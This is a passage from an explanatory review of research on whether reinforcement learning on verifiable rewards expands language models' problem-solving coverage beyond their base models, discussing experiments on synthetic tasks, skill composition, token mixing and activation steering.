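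These numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper reports an average of 201 lost problems overall but 654 among the rarely solved ones, which is impossible if both figures describe the same test. Its scores for the base model and the first GRPO run are also identical to those Yue and colleagues published, even though the training recipes differ. The mechanism is plausible without these numbers because it follows from the arithmetic of small groups.

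This remedy also conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues, who concentrate training on problems with no successes and skip those the model often solves. This method instead trains normally on the often-solved problems and protects the rest. Both reportedly preserve coverage, so it's unclear which updates reduce it most.

### Training only on hard problems

In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. When they instead updated only on problems with one, four or eight successes, coverage tended to fall, and it fell further the more successes there were.

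A model can learn from problems it always fails. In the version of the algorithm used in this experiment, a wrong answer receives a reward of −1 even if the whole group is wrong, so every update made the sampled wrong attempts less likely and raised the total probability of other attempts. Suppose a model uses one wrong approach 90% of the time, other wrong approaches 9.9% of the time and a correct one 0.1% of the time. If training halves the probability of the common mistake and the rest gain in proportion, the probability of the correct approach rises to 0.55%. Pass@256 then rises from 23% to 76%, even though the model has not been shown a correct solution.

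Whether this counts as expansion depends on the definition. The model now solves a problem that it would usually have failed in 256 attempts, but with a solution that it could already write. Many problems in this group were already within the base model's reach, since even a problem with a pass@256 of 99% produces no success in eight attempts 87% of the time.

In November 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues reported a similar experiment with ordinary GRPO in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and sorted MATH problems by difficulty, leaving out those the model still couldn't solve after training. They then trained separate models for 512 steps on different selections of the remaining problems. The table gives pass@128.

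| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems did the least damage, and it gave small improvements on two benchmarks, of about seven problems on OlympiadBench and one problem on MATH-500.

When training continued to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, even though the model was training only on hard problems. But pass@128 kept rising on the test problems that the starting model had never solved. As with the 265 problems above, some of these would have been solved on a second try without any training. That can't fully explain the rise, because training on the full dataset did not produce the same rise on the same problems. This is the best evidence among these experiments that RLVR can add to what a model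 solves in ordinary competition mathematics, although it comes from one small model that had already been instruction-trained.

The overall score fell because the model was forgetting how to solve problems it had found easy. Its average accuracy on MATH-500 declined as training on hard problems went on.

### Primacy bias

Nguyen and colleagues attribute both the slow progress on hard problems and the forgetting to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to keep relying on what it learned first. They demonstrated it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, whose training they could fully control. They pretrained the network on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then applied GRPO with a reward for naming the right digit.

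Training the pretrained network on common digits or on an even mixture reduced coverage. Training on the rare digits increased coverage at first, but later reduced it as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

To look for the same thing in language models, they tested how far training had changed the features that a model computes from a text. If the weights move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, a simple approximation describes the new model well:

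f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f gives the model's raw scores for the next token, and the gradient ∇f depends only on the starting model. When the approximation holds, training has in effect reweighted existing features without building new ones. The error of the approximation was measured as a KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on demonstrations.

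One of those two was a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so this result may help explain why Yue and colleagues found such different curves for distillation and RLVR. But the models differed in their data and starting points, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. A small change to the features doesn't rule out new abilities, because a model might solve a new problem by combining features it already has.

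Nguyen and colleagues use this account to reconcile the conflicting findings about RLVR. A model that already solves most problems of a certain kind can forget how to solve many of them but can learn to solve only a few more, so long training tends to lower its coverage. On unfamiliar tasks where it solves almost nothing, it has little to forget, and any new success raises the average. Their experiments on language models covered only familiar mathematics, so they did not test the explanation for unfamiliar tasks.

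## Training on problems the base model never solves

If Nguyen and colleagues are right about primacy bias, reinforcement learning should raise coverage most on unfamiliar tasks. Competition mathematics is a poor test of this, because base models' training data contains a lot of it and outsiders rarely know how much. Several groups have therefore invented their own tasks, so that they know what a model has been trained on, and have trained models on problems at or beyond the limit of what those models could already solve.

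### Just past the pretraining range

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated all their training data with a program. The program first lays out each problem as a graph whose points are quantities, such as the number of elephants in a zoo. An arrow from one quantity to another means the second depends on the first. The number of arrows gives the number of arithmetic operations, which ranges from 2 to 20 and sets the difficulty. The program then picks numbers and turns the graph into a story about zoos, schools or film festivals, so the same calculation can appear in different settings.

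The models had 100 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens of these problems with worked solutions. In the main experiment, the pretraining problems needed at most 10 operations. After pretraining, a model given 128 attempts per problem could solve nearly all new problems that needed up to 10 operations, some that needed 11 to 14, and almost none that needed 15 to 20.

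The scoring was unusually strict, counting a solution only if its final answer was right and every required quantity had the right inputs and value. A program checked this by identifying the quantities each step used and the value it produced, then comparing them with the original graph. This excludes the lucky guesses that inflate pass@k on AIME, and it doesn't require a language model as judge. The program could reject a valid solution that skipped an expected quantity, but it didn't penalize extra steps.

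The researchers then applied GRPO to about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with up to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little, and the reward stayed flat because nearly every group of attempts contained only failures.

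The model learned to solve problems it could not solve before by training on slightly easier ones that it already solved occasionally. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the debate, since Yue and colleagues had tested models on familiar kinds of problem where pass@k was already high. The explanation fits the results well, but the harder problems in this experiment were only longer. A problem with 18 operations needs the same addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as one with 8. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can extend a known method to longer problems, but not whether it can produce a new one.

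The gain also depended on how much difficult material the model had seen in pretraining. When problems with 8 to 10 operations, the hardest in pretraining, made up 20% of the text, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. A model that had seen almost none of these problems had learned too little for reinforcement learning to help as much. When their share was above 20%, the model started out stronger and reinforcement learning added less.

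Mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations was another way to build that foundation. Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training and reinforcement learning at equal compute. They counted one problem in reinforcement learning, with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, as equal to 20,480 tokens of mid-training. Using 80% of the compute for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the longer problems, the models did better when most of the compute went to reinforcement learning.

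### How much exposure a new setting needs

In another experiment, pretraining included zoo problems of every length but only the shortest school problems, which had two operations each. These school problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text, depending on the model. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning, split evenly between zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations.

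Models with no exposure to two-operation school problems, or only 0.1%, failed to learn the longer ones. With 1% exposure, they learned even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Two-operation problems can't have taught the models to handle long chains of reasoning, so they must have learned that from the zoo problems. The short school problems probably taught them what the quantities in a school story are and how they relate. The stories leave some of these relations unstated, such as that the total number of schools in a city is the sum of the different kinds.

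The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In another experiment, the same team again made school problems 0.1% of the pretraining text but included long ones. Even reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone then improved the models' performance on school problems. A small amount of text can evidently be enough if it covers more of the task.

It is also unclear whether the percentage or the absolute number of tokens matters. In this experiment, 1% was 100 million tokens, which would be less than 0.002% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. If the absolute number matters, a large web corpus probably gives a model enough exposure to most school and university mathematics. If the percentage matters, the corpus could contain too little text on many specialised topics.

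### Longer training and a sudden jump

Researchers most often cite *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, for the claim that long reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues write that ProRL's gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They also point out that the training data in such studies is often a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell which part of the data improved the model, or why.

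Sun and colleagues therefore built DELTA, a collection of programming tasks that they could study one family at a time. Some tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A factory has two kinds of component, pullers and painters. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot in a direction that depends on that colour, while a painter adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing factories, which they explained in the prompt, and wrote new puzzles for it so that a model could not have seen the solutions in training.

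In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all 100.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed because a program earned a reward only if it passed every test case, and none did. The researchers got the first learning signal by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. A program that passed six out of ten now scored higher than another attempt at the same puzzle that passed four, so GRPO could favour the better one.

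With partial credit alone, the score levelled off after about 100 steps, and the model produced almost no complete solutions. The researchers then went back to rewarding only complete solutions, and the model found a few. For roughly 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose sharply and was close to 100% by the end of training.

Sun and colleagues call this jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau, and interpret it as the point where the model discovered the key strategy. The jump could also have come from gradual improvement. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5% would produce about four successes per step. Every success makes similar ones more likely, and this kind of compounding growth can look flat for a long time before it becomes visible.

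This is strong evidence that training expanded what the model can solve in a practical number of attempts, but it can't establish that the starting model would never have written a solution. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance on every attempt, there would still be a 28% chance that all 12,800 attempts on the test puzzles would fail. The starting model had also been through post-training, so the result doesn't show what its base model could do.

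The method failed on a harder family of puzzles. The model earned a little more partial credit at first, then stopped improving, and never found a complete solution. The researchers also tried training the model on easier puzzles first, instead of giving partial credit. Puzzles about recognising patterns of colours prepared it for the target family, but puzzles of similar difficulty about treating colours as binary numbers did not. An intermediate task apparently has to share some of the target's solution method.

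Most mathematics training has no equivalent of these test cases, because the reward depends on a single final answer. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs that check individual steps or formal proofs could serve the same purpose.

### Combining skills the model already has

A model may be able to do each step of a solution and still fail to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can fix this. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes adjacent duplicate letters and another reverses the string. Applying these two in order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

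The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. They gave the model the definitions while it wrote practice solutions, then removed the definitions before training it on the correct solutions, so it had to memorize what each function name meant. In the second stage, the model trained on problems that used either one function or two, and the test problems combined functions that had not appeared in this stage. Some runs used reinforcement learning, and another used rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct solutions.

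| Second-stage training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one function | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two functions | 64% | 27% |

Better knowledge of the individual functions can't explain these results. The model trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. If it had applied two functions in a row with that accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of two-function problems.

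The gains also grew with the number of attempts, unlike those on standard benchmarks. On problems with five functions, a model trained on a mix of one- and two-function problems beat the starting model by 4 points at pass@1 and about 25 points at pass@1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a new skill.

Alternatively, Llama may have known how to chain operations before the experiment began, and the first stage may have suppressed that habit because each of its about 116,000 examples used only one function. Before the second stage, more than half of the model's replies to three-function problems ignored the combination entirely, for instance by working out a single function. Reinforcement learning on two-function problems eliminated this mistake, so it may have restored a general habit as well as taught a new one. If so, however, we would expect rejection fine-tuning on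 the same kind of problem to have helped more than it did.

The learned skill carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, but only in a model that had already learned the basic Countdown skills. Reinforcement learning on string problems raised that model's accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%, while a model without the basic skills failed completely.

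### When combined examples have to come first

These results help explain an earlier negative finding. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, such as finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials. The model improved at many of the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 points, but in most settings it gained little or nothing on problems that needed both skills in a pair. Yuan and colleagues point out that the OMEGA training never rewarded the model for combining skills, much like their own runs with single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on individual skills was not enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

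*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by joining them so that the answer to one became a number in the next. After reinforcement learning on pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on separate problems. This is weaker evidence of expansion than the string experiment, because the model could already solve many of the chains after training on separate problems, but it suggests the benefit isn't limited to artificial tasks.

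Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that reinforcement learning on combined problems was not enough by itself. They used demonstrations to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve single problems in arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, and gave the numbers new names to make the task unfamiliar. They then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if the demonstrations had included some chains of two. Without those, it did not improve at all, even though it could solve the individual parts.

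Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the string experiment. Much of the tension may come from the difficulty of the problems used at the start of reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues started with problems that used two functions, which their starting model could often solve if it had enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three. If none of the early attempts succeeded, the model had nothing to learn from, and the demonstrations with two parts may have produced the first successes.

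*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On problems with four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning, even with twice the training tokens. Training first on combined examples brought accuracy to 40–48%, depending on the set of functions, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also used string functions and found that reinforcement learning after combined demonstrations improved accuracy on combinations the model had not seen.

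The explanation remains untested because the experiments also differed in other ways. Yuan and colleagues used a model five times as large and trained it with reinforcement learning on about 50,000 problems instead of 1,024.

Models that learn to combine steps still combine them better in some arrangements than in others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and with new tree shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with some lopsided ones.

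### New strategies

Combining familiar steps still leaves the question of whether reinforcement learning can produce a method that nobody demonstrated. OMEGA includes a test of this, in which a familiar method works on the training problems but not on the test problems. For example, the training problems include a cubic equation that a model can solve by trying the possible fractions. One of the test problems is

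x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

where trying fractions doesn't help. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵.

After training, the model's accuracy on such problems was often still zero. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one category, but the model's solutions there used the familiar method on problems simple enough for that method to work. On problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, even though the model got better at the training problems.

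This is a hard test because the model never trained on any problem that needed the new method. The old method kept earning rewards, so training didn't push the model toward an alternative. A model that fails this test might still discover a new method if its training problems required one.

The modulo-11 experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues come closer to testing that. In evaluation problems, the model starts from a number and applies a list of operations. In inversion problems, it gets the result and has to recover the starting number. The natural method is to work forward in evaluation and to undo the operations one by one in inversion. The researchers showed the model one or both methods on problems with two to five steps, then applied reinforcement learning to both kinds with six to nine steps. The table gives pass@1 on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

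| Methods demonstrated | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The models that had seen only one method never learned the other, although it would have earned them many more rewards. Their scores on problems that didn't suit their method were close to the 9.1% expected from random guessing, so most of their rewards on those problems may have come from lucky guesses. The model that had seen both methods learned to use each on the right kind of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly selects and improves strategies that a model already has. Their runs used a small model and lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, so it remains open whether longer training on hard problems would do more.

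Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained for much longer on a simpler task and did see new procedures appear. They invented a grammar in which single letters stand for longer strings, such as c for "ae" and a for "bc". The model has to reduce a string to one letter. For "bae", it can replace "ae" with c to get "bc", then replace "bc" with a. Each step in the pretraining text applied only one rule.

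The researchers limited replies to 256 tokens and made the harder problems too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, rewarding the correct final letter in a properly formatted reply. After this training, the model could solve problems from the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

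The model did so by learning to skip steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts became common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. Later, the model also increasingly applied several independent rules at once. Because the researchers knew the full grammar, they could check that each shortcut was valid.

Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts too, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how the two methods treat a feature of the model's attempts, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose n of the G attempts at a problem succeed, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then changes the feature's probability in the direction of

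k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

which is its frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of those 4 but in 9 of the 12 failures, the difference is 50% − 75%, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on all 4 successes, including the two with the invalid shortcut.

The shortcuts were new in that no single step in the pretraining text looked like them, but each one combines steps the model had already learned. With a higher token limit, the base model might have solved some of the problems by applying one rule at a time. Training taught the model a shorter way to do something familiar. This changes what it can do within a fixed token limit, but it is a much smaller advance than inventing the substitution x = t − 2/t.

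The main result also held for a language model with ordinary pretraining. Qwen3-4B learned valid shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, and with them it could solve, in 16 attempts, problems it had rarely solved in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names, and the model could use them in one type of problem that its training had never required.

### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

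Researchers can test how much pre-training reinforcement learning needs by starting it early. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* describes such a test on a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics. The researchers saved copies of the model during pre-training and applied reinforcement learning to each.

Reinforcement learning that started after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens, it worked about as well as demonstration training followed by reinforcement learning. But some runs that started between 4 and 10 billion tokens never improved, and the 18% comes only from runs that did.

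The base model sometimes solved these problems. If its chance of success had been 2% on every GSM8K problem, it would have solved 48% of them within 32 attempts. The paper's reported rise in pass@32 therefore shows that reinforcement learning can improve coverage at a small number of attempts, but it provides little evidence about problems with success rates near zero.

On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning was less effective than training on demonstrations. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain substantially. Across these runs, models that solved more problems within several attempts before reinforcement learning generally solved more afterwards.

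Training on good demonstrations could still improve coverage more than reinforcement learning. The model's pass@32 on GSM8K was higher after training on about 23 different solutions to each problem than after reinforcement learning, whether or not the reinforcement learning came after training on demonstrations. As with distillation, those solutions could include approaches the model would hardly ever have tried.

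Experiments with chess suggest that reinforcement learning depends on a foundation from pretraining in other domains as well as mathematics. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with little pretraining made only limited gains from reinforcement learning, and that pretraining loss predicted how well a model would play after it. On harder positions, reinforcement learning could also make wrong moves more likely.

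### Solutions that were not in the training text

These experiments used small models and invented tasks, so they are far from research mathematics. Open problems are a useful test there because no training text contains a finished solution. If an AI system solves one, it can't have copied the answer, which makes it hard to argue that language models can only reproduce solutions they have seen. The system can still draw on decades of published methods and partial results, as a human mathematician would.

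Even then, researchers can't tell from the solution where the ability came from. The model may have learned the mathematics in pretraining, then learned through reinforcement learning to carry a long argument through without losing track. Or the base model might already have been able to write each part of the proof, and a long search found a combination that a single attempt would almost never produce. To tell which happened, researchers would have to give the same problem to the base model and to later versions of it, with the same tools and number of attempts, before the solution entered anyone's training data.

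## Where the trained model differs from the base model

Researchers also study what reinforcement learning added by comparing the base and trained models directly, either token by token or by looking inside the networks. They mostly find small, scattered differences, and many conclude that the base model already had the ability. That conclusion doesn't follow from this finding alone, because a few small differences can matter a great deal.

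### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues, who had also tested power sampling and the opening word "Alright", had the base model Qwen3-4B write solutions with occasional help from its trained version:

1. Both models read the problem and everything written so far.
2. The program finds each model's most probable next token.
3. If these two tokens are the same, the base model samples the next token in the usual way.
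4. If they differ, the program uses the trained model's token.
5. The program adds the new token to the text that both models read, and repeats.

In a mixture of the base and trained models, the trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. The mixture's pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems was 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone, so it recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered at least 86% of the gain for each of three pairs of models.

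One AIME 2025 problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives families of 67 and 51 pairs. Both families contain (0, 0), so the answer is 117, not 118. The base model could find the factors but got the problem wrong in all 16 attempts. In one reply from the mixture, after the text reached 118, the base model's first choice was to start a new section, while the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check for overlap and corrected the total.

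Most of the borrowed tokens are harder to interpret. In 38 successful replies to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or reflective words such as "Wait".

Most of the mixture's gain after the opening word depended on the trained model's choices, not simply on avoiding random sampling wherever the models disagreed. When the researchers started replies with "Alright" and used the base model's own first choice at those points, the score was 14.7%, compared with 13.2% for the opening word alone.

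The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the confidence interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole reply, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, solved only 61.5%. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful without the usual loss of variety. But the mixture runs both models at every token, so each attempt uses more computation. Zhang and colleagues also note that these results don't show that training created solutions the base model could never write.

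### Why a sparse change can carry new information

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. They compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500 and found that the trained model preferred a different token at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, its preferred token ranked, on average, about second among the base model's options. They argue that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already has and does not add capabilities.

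In their main experiment, a program replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and the mixture's accuracy exactly matched the trained model's. This result follows almost entirely from the design. Both models used greedy decoding, so the mixture wrote the trained model's token whether or not the two agreed, and it would have produced practically the same text as the trained model whatever training had taught it. Zhang and colleagues' version is more informative because the base model sampled freely wherever the two models' first choices agreed.

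Even there, supplying 4% of a long reply gives the trained model a lot of influence. The mixture's replies averaged about 6,200 tokens, of which roughly 250 came from the trained model. If each of those tokens settled a choice between two equally likely options, the trained model would have supplied about 250 bits of information. Specifying one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers takes only about 10 bits. Similarly, a chess master who overrules a beginner on two moves out of 50 may decide the game, even if the beginner had considered both moves.

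A token's high rank also doesn't show that the base model could have written the solution. Suppose a solution depends on ten tokens, and the base model ranks each one second and gives it a probability of 20%. The base model would produce all ten about once in 10 million attempts.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) swapped tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it. Using an average of 38 tokens per reply from the weaker trained version raised the base model's AIME 2024 score from 8% to over 25%, which matched that version. Using 29 base-model tokens per reply lowered the trained version's score to about 8%. The stronger version scored 44.8%, and the base model needed about 280 of its tokens per reply to match it. More training therefore seems to change more token choices, although the swapped tokens were still under 8% of the text.

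At positions where the models' predictions differed substantially, the trained model's top prediction was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. But the stronger version also changed some predictions that the base model had made confidently.

Sparse changes are not a reliable sign that training taught a model nothing new. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, paired the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Training on another model's solutions can add methods that a base model lacks. Even so, replacing about 20% of the base model's tokens, a less sparse change, recovered about 91% of the difference in pass@8.

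### Steering the base model from inside

Borrowed tokens supply part of the answer's text, so a more demanding test is to give the base model only a hint about what kind of step to take next. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by changing the base model's activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

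They first had to find out what kinds of step the trained models take. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few patterns:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature. The autoencoder sets all but a few of the strengths to zero. Researchers then read the text where a feature is strong to work out what the feature represents.

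The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning from each trained model and averaged the activations within each sentence. Sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 15 features sorted the sentences into groups, and another language model named them, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".
2. They ran the base model over the trained model's solutions and found where its first choice differed from the token in the text. For each group, they trained a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, made the trained model's token more likely. A small network learned how strongly to add it.
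3. The base model then solved new problems. Whenever the two models preferred different tokens, the trained model's activations determined which group the next step belonged to, and the program added that group's direction to the base model.

The trained model therefore determined when an intervention occurred and which kind of step it encouraged, while the base model generated the text. The table shows the results on MATH-500. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Distill-32B was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

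| Base model | Trained model | Base score | Steered base score | Trained score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
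| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, but only 11% for the five models whose training included demonstrations. The 76% average is high partly because it includes small models and easy problems. For the two larger Open-Reasoner-Zero models, steering closed only about half of the gap on the two sets of MATH problems.

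One problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong without steering. With steering at about 12% of its tokens, it first arrived at 1, then wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and got the correct answer of 17. A steering direction that encourages calculation doesn't contain the numbers 8, −8 and 1, so the base model must have supplied them. This is better evidence that the base model can carry out the steps itself than token replacement provides.

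However, the researchers trained the directions, and the network that set their strength, on the trained model's solutions to nearly 10,000 questions, so the directions did not come from the base model alone. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, that network has about 800,000 weights, far more than the 13 numbers that were enough for Morris and colleagues. The base model also got a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the trained models' prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompt, and a better prompt might have closed that part without steering.

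The researchers tested the full method and versions with parts removed on two of the Open-Reasoner-Zero models. The full method closed about 77% of the gap on average over GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions reduced it to 28% for the larger model and made the smaller one slightly worse than the unsteered base model. So the steering depended on information from the trained model about both when to steer and which kind of step to choose.

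Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while training on demonstrations changes the steps themselves. This fits the earlier finding that distillation raised coverage where reinforcement learning did not. But they acknowledge that the low figure for demonstrations might instead mean their method is bad at finding the right directions in those cases.

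### Following features through training

Comparing two finished models doesn't show how the differences between them developed. To track this, in September 2026 *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* trained a single autoencoder on pooled activations from before and during reinforcement learning, then kept it fixed so that each feature had the same meaning throughout. Separate autoencoders for each stage would not have helped much, because feature number 100 in one need not match feature number 100 in another.

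The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a base model. Only about ten of its 12,288 features changed substantially, and most of those were near the network's output. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

The paper reports that adding the strengthened features to the original model (steering) recovered about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but most of that gain was in formatting. When an answer had to be both correct and inside the required marks, the original model scored 5.0%, compared with 19.2% with steering and 17.5% with reinforcement learning. When any correct answer counted, the original model scored 27.5%, compared with 33.3% with steering and 30.8% with reinforcement learning, and these differences are small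 enough to be chance. Longer training improved the mathematics more, raising the score that ignored formatting from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps.

The researchers also identified a group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. Holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the base model didn't only lack these features. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the model to keep a calculation going, which holding the features at a constant level can't reproduce.

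The small number of changed features is limited evidence of how much the model changed, because the researchers measured the changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. The autoencoder also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so anything new could be in the part it missed.

### Probes for mistakes

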